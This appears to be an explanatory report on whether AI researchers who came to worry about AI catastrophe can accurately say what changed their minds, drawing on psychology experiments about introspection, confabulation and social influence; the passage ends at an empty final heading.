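# How far to trust AI researchers' own explanations of why they came to worry about AI risk

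## What a stated reason claims and how it can be wrong

AI risk concern is the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction or the loss of human control, and that the danger deserves action now. The basic argument is that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, those systems may have goals that do not match ours, and nobody has a proven way to keep control of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw "meaningful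 risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Nobody can settle by experiment, in advance, how dangerous AI will be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes assessing the risk as still far more a matter of prediction than of empirical science. Outsiders therefore rely on people who know the technology, and they tend to listen most closely to specialists who once thought the danger was nonsense. Here, a convert is a researcher who dismissed or ignored the danger and later came to take it seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, are the best known converts.

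People who try to inform other researchers about AI risk study converts' stories closely, partly because they have little other evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, points to a lack of data on which safety arguments experts find most plausible. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns asked 28 authors from leading machine learning conferences to rate introductory readings on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they found them. As commenters on the study noticed, these ratings do not show what changes minds, because a reader can like a text without changing their opinion.

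Outreach groups also judge their work by what people tell them. Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-to-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals, reported in *Arkose is closing* that 78% of those who gave feedback said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so the positive answers came from about two in five of the people called.

Converts also matter to outreach as messengers. Under the forum post *Yoshua Bengio how rogue AIs may arise*, one commenter hoped that Hinton and Bengio would push some of their networks into safety work, or at least make the subject more respectable. Converts' explanations of why they came to worry guide what others do. If converts credit an essay when a colleague's worry persuaded them, outreach groups may hand out essays to little effect.

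### The causal claim

A stated reason is the argument, event or experience that a convert says changed their mind. "Argument A changed my mind" is a claim about cause and effect, and the speaker cannot have observed all of that process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes a test from the philosopher David Lewis, under which, when two events both happened, one causally depends on the other if it would not have happened without the other.

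So a researcher who credits A implies that, without A and with everything else the same, they would still be dismissing the danger. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. The researcher can remember reading A, thinking it was good and worrying afterwards, but all three memories would be just as accurate if a month of lunches with a worried colleague had changed their mind instead.

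The test is known to fail when a belief has two causes that are each strong enough alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares this to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, which would stand on either the four or the fifth alone. A convert with two sufficient reasons would still have changed their mind if either one had been missing, so by the test the change depends on neither. Naming one of them is then a fair but partial answer, and an outreach group that copied only that one would still do well. In this report, A is decisive if the person would not have changed their mind without A.

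### Three questions in one answer

A researcher who explains why they came to worry about AI risk may be answering any of three questions: what caused the belief, what justifies it, or what caused them to say it aloud. People mix these answers together in conversation, and most of the confusion about how far to trust such researchers comes from this.

What causes an action or belief can easily differ from what justifies it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a corrupt Chancellor brings in a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may still reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for having it, although it isn't why she acted. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, a brain lesion causes a woman to have some groundless beliefs. The lesion is a reason why she has them, but she has no reasons of her own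 for them.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a harder case that is closer to the converts' situation. A superstitious lawyer has a client whom everybody believes guilty of eight murders. The lawyer's cards indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth, and the lawyer believes them. The lawyer then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The crimes are so grisly, and the wish to have caught the killer so strong, that only the cards, and not the argument, could have persuaded the lawyer. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. The philosopher Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, since the lawyer's belief comes solely from the cards.

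Whoever is right about the lawyer, the reasoning is just as good for the jury. The same applies to worries about AI. Suppose a researcher began to worry because an admired friend worried, and later found a strong argument that she now sincerely gives as her reason. She has misreported the cause of her belief, but the belief may still be well justified, and the argument is no weaker or stronger as a result. The accuracy of her account therefore doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. A false account does undermine the inference from "this changed her mind" to "this will change other people's".

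A person's reason for holding a belief now can also differ from their reason for first forming it, even if no one has done anything wrong. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia but have no idea where they learned it, and if pressed, they would come up with an answer anyway.

People sometimes disclose a belief, meaning they state it in public, long after forming it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from the AI company Anthropic, after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts that Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private, and that his thread prompted a string of other warnings from people in the industry. This is one person's testimony about colleagues, but if it is accurate, much of what looked like a wave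 of new belief that month was older belief that people now had an occasion to state. The date of a public statement is only the latest date by which someone could have formed the belief.

### Rival causes

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (October 2022), Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, described his conversations with between 100 and 200 academics. He noticed that the subject had become much easier to raise over the years, and he offered several explanations: his pitch might have improved, AI systems had become good enough for people to picture the problem, some respected academics now took the risk seriously, and he was more senior, so people trusted him more by default.

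A change of mind has four candidate causes. An argument persuades by its content, whoever presents it. A capability shock is an AI system doing something its observers thought was years away. A social cue is a sign of what peers or respected people believe, such as a former supervisor signing an open letter. It can change a belief or make an existing one safe to voice, and it need not contain any argument. The messenger effect is the part of a message's influence that comes from who delivers it, so unlike a social cue, it requires a message.

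Hobbhahn could not say how much each cause had contributed, even with well over a hundred conversations to compare. A convert has only their own case and has to reconstruct it from memory. Separating the causes usually takes a deliberate comparison. The readings that Gates and Burns's 28 researchers rated highest tended to be by machine learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical, so the ratings alone don't show whether the text or the author's name made the difference. One commenter proposed showing the same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but replied that they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers to test it.

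A report can also go wrong after the cause has done its work. Take the researcher whose admired friend worried first:

- She may confabulate, which means sincerely giving a false explanation of her own behaviour or belief, with no intent to deceive. She read a well-known paper the same month and honestly thinks the paper did it.
- She may engage in post-hoc rationalization, finding reasons that justify the belief after she formed it on other grounds. The reasons may be excellent. The mistake comes when somebody asks what changed her mind and she hands over the best of them.
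- Her memory may be faulty. She may put the paper before the worry when it came after, or recall having been more dismissive than she was.
- She may tailor the account to her audience, knowing perfectly well that her friend mattered and leaving the friend out.

People can tailor their stated reasons to an audience without lying, since a person with several true reasons has to choose which to mention. Gates and Burns's respondents disliked philosophical approaches and anything "speculative", and they wanted empirical evidence. Hobbhahn found that academics took the problem less seriously when he opened with extinction. A convert addressing machine learning colleagues therefore has good reason to mention an experimental result or a startling new model and leave out a philosopher's book or a friend's opinion.

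### Triggers and standing conditions

Even a researcher who explains a change of mind honestly and accurately usually gives only part of the cause. If a lit match falls on dry leaves and starts a fire, almost everyone will say the match caused it, though the dryness was also necessary. The match is the trigger, the last factor to arrive before the change. The dryness is a standing condition, a factor already in place that the trigger needed in order to work.

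Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews experiments on why people pick out some factors as causes over others. When an outcome needs two factors together, people give the unusual one a higher rating as a cause. For example, they rate lightning above dry leaves as a cause of a forest fire. When either factor would have been enough alone, they favour the more ordinary one. Woodward argues that these habits are far from arbitrary and may partly track which factor it would be best to act on. The experiments concern simple everyday scenes, and people may not judge the causes of their own beliefs in the same way. Still, the pattern suggests that a researcher who has had years of background exposure to the argument and one astonishing afternoon with a chatbot will give the afternoon as the reason for their worry.

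A formula shows why that could mislead. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks the danger into four statements:

- A: within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
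- D: given all that, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

Suppose a researcher puts B at 0.2, C at 0.5 and D at 0.5. If B and C are independent, the chance of at least one of them is 0.6, and multiplying by D gives 0.3. If a new model then moves this researcher's estimate of A from 0.05 to 0.5, the risk goes from 1.5% to 15% with no other change of view. This researcher can truthfully say that the model changed their mind, much as Bengio writes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 cut his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. But the model had this effect only because the researcher already gave some weight to the old arguments about goals and misuse. A colleague who puts both B and C at zero gets a risk of zero, however impressive the model.

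Timing evidence consists of dated records of what a person or group had met, said and done before and after a change of mind. It is the best check on memory available, but it favours triggers, because a model release or a resignation has a date and a slowly growing familiarity does not. Some datable event will have happened in the weeks before any change of mind, so timing evidence is better at ruling causes out than at confirming them. If a researcher says A made them worry but was already voicing the worry before A appeared, A did not cause it. If they had known about A for ten years without worrying, A was not the trigger, though it may well have been a standing condition.

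### What one report is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a value on a convert's word. Start with a prior, the probability that A was decisive before the convert has said anything, and set it at 0.30. Suppose that converts for whom A was decisive name it with probability 0.8, and that converts for whom it was not decisive name it anyway with probability 0.4. Then

P(decisive | named) = (0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

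In a group of 100 converts, say A was decisive for 30, and 24 of those name it. A was not decisive for the other 70, but 28 of them (0.4) name it too. So 52 people credit A, and 24 of them, or 0.46, are right. If only 0.2 of the 70 named A by mistake, that would be 14 people, and 24 of the 38 who credit A, or 0.63, would be right.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI researchers. How much a report adds depends on the ratio of the second figure to the third, which is two in the first calculation and four in the other. If the two figures were equal, the convert's account would leave the probability at 0.30, however sincere the convert. Experiments on self-knowledge and dated records of converts' earlier views give evidence about those two figures. The 0.8 falls if people whose minds A really changed tend to credit a more recent or more striking event. The 0.4 rises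 as A becomes a widely known explanation, because a convert who is unsure what happened can then adopt it without noticing.

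## Experiments on whether people know the causes of their own judgments

Psychologists can test in the laboratory whether people know what influenced their judgments. They expose one group to a possible cause, keep it from another group and otherwise treat the two alike, so any reliable difference between the groups' judgments comes from that cause. Then they ask people what influenced them and compare the answers with the measured effect. An AI researcher's past change of mind can't be tested this way, because it can't be rerun with one cause removed.

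In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier experiments of this sort and ran several more. In one, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their feelings about the man had affected these ratings. Those who disliked him said that his looks, accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. Similarly, a researcher whose worry made the arguments for AI risk look better could mistakenly believe that the arguments had caused the worry.

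People also attribute their judgments to things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson showed 90 students a short documentary, some of them with a power saw running in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on the students' ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier showed both errors. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people could not find it. Once they were stuck, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had also found that a different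 hint, twirling a weight on a cord, helped nobody. Some people saw this useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited it and denied that the moving cord had influenced them.

People's denials that something influenced them are no more reliable than their claims about what did. When experimenters told participants the real cause of their judgments, a typical reply was that the idea was very interesting and many people probably did react that way, but they themselves had not.

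### Plausible causes and the observer test

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgment by picking a plausible cause for that sort of judgment, rather than by remembering how they made it. They decide what is plausible using theories absorbed from their culture or formed from experience. On this account, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that no one he strongly dislikes was there. He may well be right, because people name the true cause when it is plausible and comes easily to mind. They go wrong when the true cause seems too trivial or too odd.

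If this theory is right and people work out their reasons from general theories, outsiders who share those theories should arrive at the same reasons without having made the judgment. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it described her as having superb academic credentials, whether it described her as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether it described her as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers saw no file and answered questions such as how much they would like someone they knew to be attractive.

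The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports compared with real effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

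The readers accurately reported what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence, but the observers' guesses also correlated 0.98 with the real effects, since it is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem clever. For the other three qualities, the readers' reports were no better than chance, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

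That standard applies to researchers who came to worry about AI risk. Many people who have never met an AI researcher would guess that the release of ChatGPT alarmed those who changed their minds in 2023. A researcher who gives that explanation may be right, but an outsider could have given it too.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could seldom prove that a particular person's reason was false. A student who said the noise had spoiled the film might have been the one student for whom it did. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way around this problem. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020), a doctoral thesis from the same research group at Lund University in Sweden, describes their method.

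The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some trials he used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected. In most of these trials, participants accepted it as their own choice and gave reasons for preferring it that matched the face in their hand. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters asked participants whether they would notice such a swap, and almost everyone said yes.

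The researchers called the effect choice blindness, and they and others have since found it with jam, tea, financial decisions and eyewitness testimony. When people justify a choice they never made, they cannot be reporting what caused it. Johansson's group also compared these justifications with the ones people gave for their real choices and found no difference in emotional tone or meaning, so a listener cannot tell an invented reason from a real one by how it sounds.

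Faces are an easy target, because few people care much which of two strangers looks nicer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried the method on current political issues in Sweden, such as whether the state should take back control of elementary schools from local municipalities. Their first experiment had 140 participants and the second, which repeated it, had 232. The procedure went as follows:

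1. Participants rated 12 statements on a tablet, on a scale from complete disagreement (0) to complete agreement (100), and rated how confident they were in each answer.
2. The experimenter returned and went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale, so that a supporter now appeared as an opponent.
3. Half the participants only read out each answer and confirmed it. The others also explained why they held that view. Everyone could press a button to change an answer.
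4. Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, and again about a week later.

Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second, and accepted the rest as their own. Their later ratings moved towards the false answers. Across both experiments, people who had only confirmed an altered answer shifted by about 20 points within minutes, and were still about 10 points away from their original view a week later. Those who had also argued for it shifted by about 30 points, and were still about 20 points away after a week. By then, more than 40% of the accepted answers were on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original rating. Answers that the software had not altered barely moved.

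Explaining a belief can strengthen it, even when the person did not hold the belief until somebody asked for an explanation. But the evidence that arguing has an effect is weaker than the evidence that the false answer does. Participants who had to give reasons corrected slightly more of the altered answers, 53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second. The answers they let through may therefore have been ones they cared less about, which would shift more easily anyway. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, the explaining group had moved only about three points further, which could be chance. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer also did not shift more.

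In the 1950s the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King asked people to argue for particular predictions, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Their own views then moved further towards the predictions than those of a group who had not argued for them.

A researcher who goes public about AI risk will explain the decision in interviews, talks and essays, perhaps dozens of times. It is reasonable to suspect that arguing for a belief makes it firmer. If so, how strongly the researcher now holds the belief, or how fluently they defend it, is weak evidence of how strong their original reason was. The parallel with the Swedish participants is loose, because nobody has tricked the researcher about which side they are on, and the experiment changed opinions on policy, not beliefs about one's own reasons.

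### What the critics got right

In 1978, soon after Nisbett and Wilson published their conclusions, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the theory never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that readers did have some access to their own reasons. The original correlations were also unreliable, since each compared only five pairs of group averages, one for each factor, and averages can hide individuals who reported their reasons accurately. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) added that the review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

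Some of the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson counted as errors may have been true. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the target word. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But if 10% would have given the target word anyway, the cue was decisive for only about half of those who gave it. Even for that half, the cue might not have worked if their mothers hadn't used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that participants may often have been right to call some other factor more important.

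Their best-known demonstration has a similar problem. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied it had mattered. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that the shoppers were probably not responding directly to position. A shopper who works from left to right and prefers the latest pair unless it seems worse will end up on the right, and can accurately say she chose the pair that seemed best. Newell and Shanks held that a fair test requires asking people about what actually drove their decision, before they forget.

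Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had made a related distinction in 1980. People can report what they are paying attention to during a task or just after it, and these reports are useful data. But when a researcher asks about something they never paid attention to, they have no memory of it to report, so they infer an answer.

These objections are a strong defence of self-reports as accounts of what someone was thinking, but a weaker defence of self-reports about what caused a judgment, which matter more to outreach groups. The students who heard the power saw had watched the film only once, so to say whether the noise had changed their ratings, they had to guess how they would have rated it in silence. They guessed badly, though it may be unfair to call that a failure of introspection. Someone who credits an argument for their worry about AI risk is also guessing, in their case about whether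 they would have become worried without it.

### Recent tests of self-knowledge

Recent researchers have asked people narrower questions and got more accurate answers. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described in a table by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The participants then reported how much weight they had put on each feature, and the researchers estimated from the choices the weights each person had used. Only 40% of participants weighed all the features and added them up. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding on a single feature. Many older studies had assumed that everybody weighs all the features, and fitting the wrong model to someone's choices can make an accurate report look wrong.

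The weights people reported giving to each feature correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of choices between homes. The average was 0.57 in a study where people chose between real films and had to watch a trailer for one they picked. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes relied on one feature and only had to name it. Without the people who relied on one feature, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Before publishing, the researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the result. Their average prediction was 0.44, and none predicted more than 0.80.

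Morris and colleagues also repeated the observer test under conditions that favoured the observers. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and was paid a bonus for accuracy. The choosers' own reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did for homes, and five times as much for films. People seem to know something about their own reasons that others do not learn by watching their behaviour.

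Participants knew less about how they had combined the features. People who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not. Few studies measure this ratio, which determines how much evidence a stated reason provides. It happens to equal the ratio in the previous section's first worked example, which ended at a probability of 0.46. Choosing a flat is very different from changing one's mind about AI, but the result shows that a report can be far better than guesswork and still leave the odds that it is true close to even.

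Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, got more moderate results from a shorter task of 14 choices among three options with six features each. The weights people reported correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and at 0.39 for songs. The two studies calculated their correlations differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of anybody's weights, even simulated people with perfect self-knowledge scored just 0.59 to 0.65. Real participants were therefore closer to perfect self-knowledge than 0.5 suggests. A day later, the reported weights predicted about 81.5% of people's new choices, against 83.6% for the weights fitted to their earlier ones.

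Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, found almost no self-knowledge. When 471 people named the feature that mattered most to them, only 12.9% named the one their choices indicated, and random guessing among the nine features would give about 11%. But each person made only 27 choices between two foods, which is little data for estimating how much each of nine features mattered, so errors in the estimates probably explain some of the mismatch. Morris and colleagues had used 100 choices because their simulations showed that fewer were not enough.

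None of these studies found a good way to tell who is accurate. In Morris and colleagues' studies, participants' accuracy ranged from perfect to worse than chance, and neither reasoning ability nor how introspective people rated themselves reliably predicted it. Cash and Oppenheimer's participants rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 for every kind of choice, including songs, where they were least accurate. A researcher's certainty about what changed their mind is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

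### From the laboratory to a change over months

People report their reasons accurately when they decided recently and deliberately, based on a few explicit considerations they attended to at the time, especially if the true cause is also the one common sense would suggest. They report them poorly when the cause was part of the background, when it seemed too small to matter, or when a more conspicuous possible cause was present. Morris and colleagues' participants had nearly ideal conditions for accurate reports. They saw the features in a table, made their choices one after another, and were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

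A researcher's change of mind over several months meets few of these conditions. Nisbett and Wilson thought that delay was perhaps the greatest threat to accuracy, because people forget the real influence, replace it with a plausible one and give more stereotyped explanations as time passes. They also expected people to match large effects with large causes. Reversing a view held for a whole career feels like a large effect, so a startling new model will seem a more plausible cause than a run of lunchtime conversations or a doctoral student's persistent questions. A researcher also doesn't have 100 trials to learn from, since most people change their minds about AI risk only once, and other researchers' stories supply ready-made explanations. People also fail to notice how those around them influence them, and they remember poorly what they used to think.

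Other differences give more reason to trust researchers' accounts of why they came to worry about AI risk. Someone who spends three weeks looking for the flaw in a technical argument and fails to find it has attended to it far more closely than shoppers attend to stockings. Researchers often leave emails, notes and talks that can jog their memory. The stakes are also high for them, and weakly held answers were the easiest to alter in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments. On average, participants were far more confident in the answers they corrected than in those they let through (77 against 58 out of 100 in the second experiment). Those who did better on a short test of careful reasoning also caught more of the alterations. These results are more reassuring about a researcher who had thought hard about AI risk and rejected it than about one who had never given it much attention.

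No experiment has followed people through a change of mind as slow and consequential as coming to worry about AI risk, so nobody knows how these factors balance out. The laboratory work does suggest which parts of a researcher's account to rely on. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of facts about themselves, such as what they were attending to, what they felt and what they intended. "I read the paper in March and spent a week trying to refute it" is a statement of such facts, and records may confirm it. "The paper is why I changed my mind" is a causal judgment, and most of the errors in these experiments were in causal judgments.

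An unexpected reason also deserves more weight than a standard one, because converts are unlikely to name it unless it mattered. Suppose half of the people persuaded by an obscure seminar talk would credit it, but only one in twenty of those who heard it and were persuaded by something else would do so. If the chance that the talk persuaded a convert who heard it starts at 0.05, it rises to about 0.34 when the convert names the talk.

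## Experiments on whether people notice the influence of others and of the messenger

Two of the four possible causes of a change of mind, social cues and messenger effects, come from other people. To test whether people notice such influence, psychologists have run experiments like Nisbett and Wilson's in which the possible cause is other people's opinions or behaviour.

### Party endorsements

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave American students a made-up newspaper report about a welfare programme. The first of his four studies recruited 48 liberals and 31 conservatives, most with strong feelings about welfare. One version of the programme paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus housing subsidies, food stamps and job training. The other paid $250 and offered little else. No real American programme at the time was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.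 Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats but only 10% of House Republicans supported the programme, and the other half read the reverse.

Students rated their support from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the programme and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives averaged 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Whether the programme was generous or harsh made no significant overall difference to either group. Yet when students rated how much various factors had contributed to their views, on another 1-to-7 scale, they gave 5.71 to the details of the proposal, 5.88 to their own philosophy of government and only 3.25 to what the typical Democrat or Republican believes.

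The second study, with 54 liberals, included students who were told nothing about either party's position, because a student judging the details might reasonably say that the details mattered most. These students preferred the generous programme (4.75 against 3.31). Students who read that Democrats backed the harsh programme or that Republicans backed the generous one had the opposite preference (5.00 for the harsh programme, 3.20 for the generous one). But they did not rate the parties' influence significantly higher than students without party information did. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the rest.

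The students may have been persuaded by the politicians' arguments quoted in the reports, or may have known they were following their party but been embarrassed to say so. Cohen therefore ran a further test with 29 liberals, leaving out the quotations and having them seal anonymous answers in envelopes. Support still fell from 5.20 to 4.07 among those who learned that Democrats opposed the programme, and again they did not rate the parties' influence significantly higher.

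Cohen called this blindness to group influence, which is slightly too strong. In each of four separate samples, students who knew the parties' positions rated the parties' influence about half a point higher than students who did not (for example, 3.46 against 2.91). No single difference was statistically significant, but the samples were small, and four differences of nearly the same size in the same direction suggest that students had some sense of the influence, though they rated it far below that of the details.

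Students who followed their party had still read the report, since they listed as many thoughts about it as the others and remembered as many details. In the last study, 49 liberals read about a job training programme and wrote editorials that they believed would reach policy makers. Without party information, 76% wrote in favour. Among those who read that Democrats opposed the programme, 71% wrote against it. They also pictured the programme differently, with 54% describing it as mainly harsh, for instance as pushing poor people into menial work, against 16% of the others. They then credited the details with more influence on their views than the others did (6.00 against 5.19).

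Something similar could happen to a researcher who learns that a respected colleague worries about AI risk. She might reread an argument she once dismissed and find that an AI system with the wrong goals now sounds like an engineering fault instead of a film plot. If she says the argument persuaded her, she is describing her thinking accurately but leaving out why the argument looked different the second time.

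Cohen expected groups to have most influence when what people are judging is ambiguous. He accepted that content could outweigh the group's influence under other conditions; liberals, for example, might well reject a Democratic plan to abolish all welfare. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports a newer study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague, which found that clear policy information made people less likely to follow their party. Encouraging people to think harder had no measurable effect. Since the evidence on AI risk is often far from clear, these results give little reason to hope that careful thought alone protects researchers from social cues.

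### Neighbours' electricity use

While Cohen studied students' opinions, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, studied what ordinary households did. They first surveyed 810 Californians by telephone, asking how often they tried to save energy and how important four reasons for doing so were to them. They separately asked about related beliefs, such as how much money saving energy would save and how often their neighbours tried to do it.

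| Reason for saving energy | Importance people gave it (1 to 4) | Correlation between the related belief and their own efforts |
|---|---|---|
| It protects the environment | 3.41 | 0.06 |
| It benefits society | 3.17 | 0.23 |
| It saves money | 3.07 | 0.03 |
| Other people are doing it | 2.93 | 0.45 |

People gave the least importance to other people's behaviour, but it was the best predictor of their own. This survey can't establish the cause, because people who save energy may assume that their neighbours do too. The stated reasons were also informative, since people who gave more importance to money or the environment reported trying harder to save energy when Nolan and colleagues put all the answers into one statistical model.

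They then ran an experiment in San Marcos, California, starting with 981 households. Over several weeks they hung notices on each household's door recommending ways to save electricity, such as using fans instead of air conditioning. They randomly assigned each household one kind of notice. One kind gave no reason, and the others appealed to the environment, society, saving money, or the fact that most people in the community were already doing it.

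Residents of 371 households later said they had read the notices, and 271 of these households had usable meter readings. The households that read about their neighbours used 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day while the notices were going out, against 14.17 for the other groups combined, or about 8% less after allowing for earlier use. When interviewers asked residents to rate from 1 to 4 how much the notices had motivated them, this group gave the lowest average of the five groups, 1.76.

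In the month after the last notice, the difference in electricity use was no longer statistically significant. The group's motivation rating was clearly lower only than that of households that read about the environment (2.07), and was statistically indistinguishable from that of households whose notices gave no reason (1.94). We can safely conclude only that the households that changed most did not feel more motivated than the others. Each household saw only one kind of notice, so residents had to guess how much electricity they would have used without it.

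### Seeing influence in others

People notice this kind of influence more readily in others than in themselves. The liberals who wrote editorials for Cohen rated the influence of their party's lawmakers on themselves at 3.43. They put it at 5.24 for the average Democrat at their university and 5.61 for the average Republican. Most of those who knew that Democrats opposed the programme wrote against it, so their rating of other Democrats seems to describe them more accurately than their rating of themselves.

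In *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007) asked 44 Princeton students to vote on 18 proposals about university life, each with a randomly assigned note on whether a panel of fellow students supported it. Students agreed with the panel on 10.55 proposals on average, compared with the 9 expected by chance. Each student then saw their own voting record and one that supposedly belonged to another student, which agreed with the panel exactly as often. Students rated the panel's influence on themselves at 3.07 out of 7 and on the other student at 3.61. They also remembered agreeing with the panel less often than the other student had.

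Pronin and colleagues call the cause an introspection illusion. People judging themselves search their thoughts, find plenty about the proposals and little about the panel, and conclude that the panel did not matter. When they judge someone else, they give the person's votes as much weight as the person's thoughts. To test whether the difference arose only because people can't see others' thoughts, the researchers had 32 Stanford students write down every thought they had while voting on three state issues. Another 32 students each read one voter's thoughts and votes. The readers still rated the party's influence on the voters at 4.84, compared with the voters' own rating of 3.97.

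That gap shows that people judge themselves and others by different standards, but not which judgment is right. In the study with 18 proposals, the panel changed only about one and a half votes per student. Students who said they had mostly followed the content of the proposals were therefore largely right about themselves, and may have judged the other student unfairly. A critic who says worried AI researchers are following a fashion could be making the same mistake.

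Some people may deny being influenced because conformity sounds bad, but that cannot be the whole explanation. In a survey of 16 kinds of influence, Pronin and colleagues found that students denied the undesirable kinds more. They also asked 40 owners of an iPod, then a fashionable music player, how much social influence had led them to get it. Some had first read that such influence is good because it helps people connect, and others that it is bad. Both groups said it had affected them less than it had affected the average student. Plowman's undergraduate thesis, *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?* (2020), found the same among 287 iPhone owners at a different university. Students who answered about a close friend instead rated the friend as no different from the average student, so people seem to deny influence only for themselves.

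### When the content does the work

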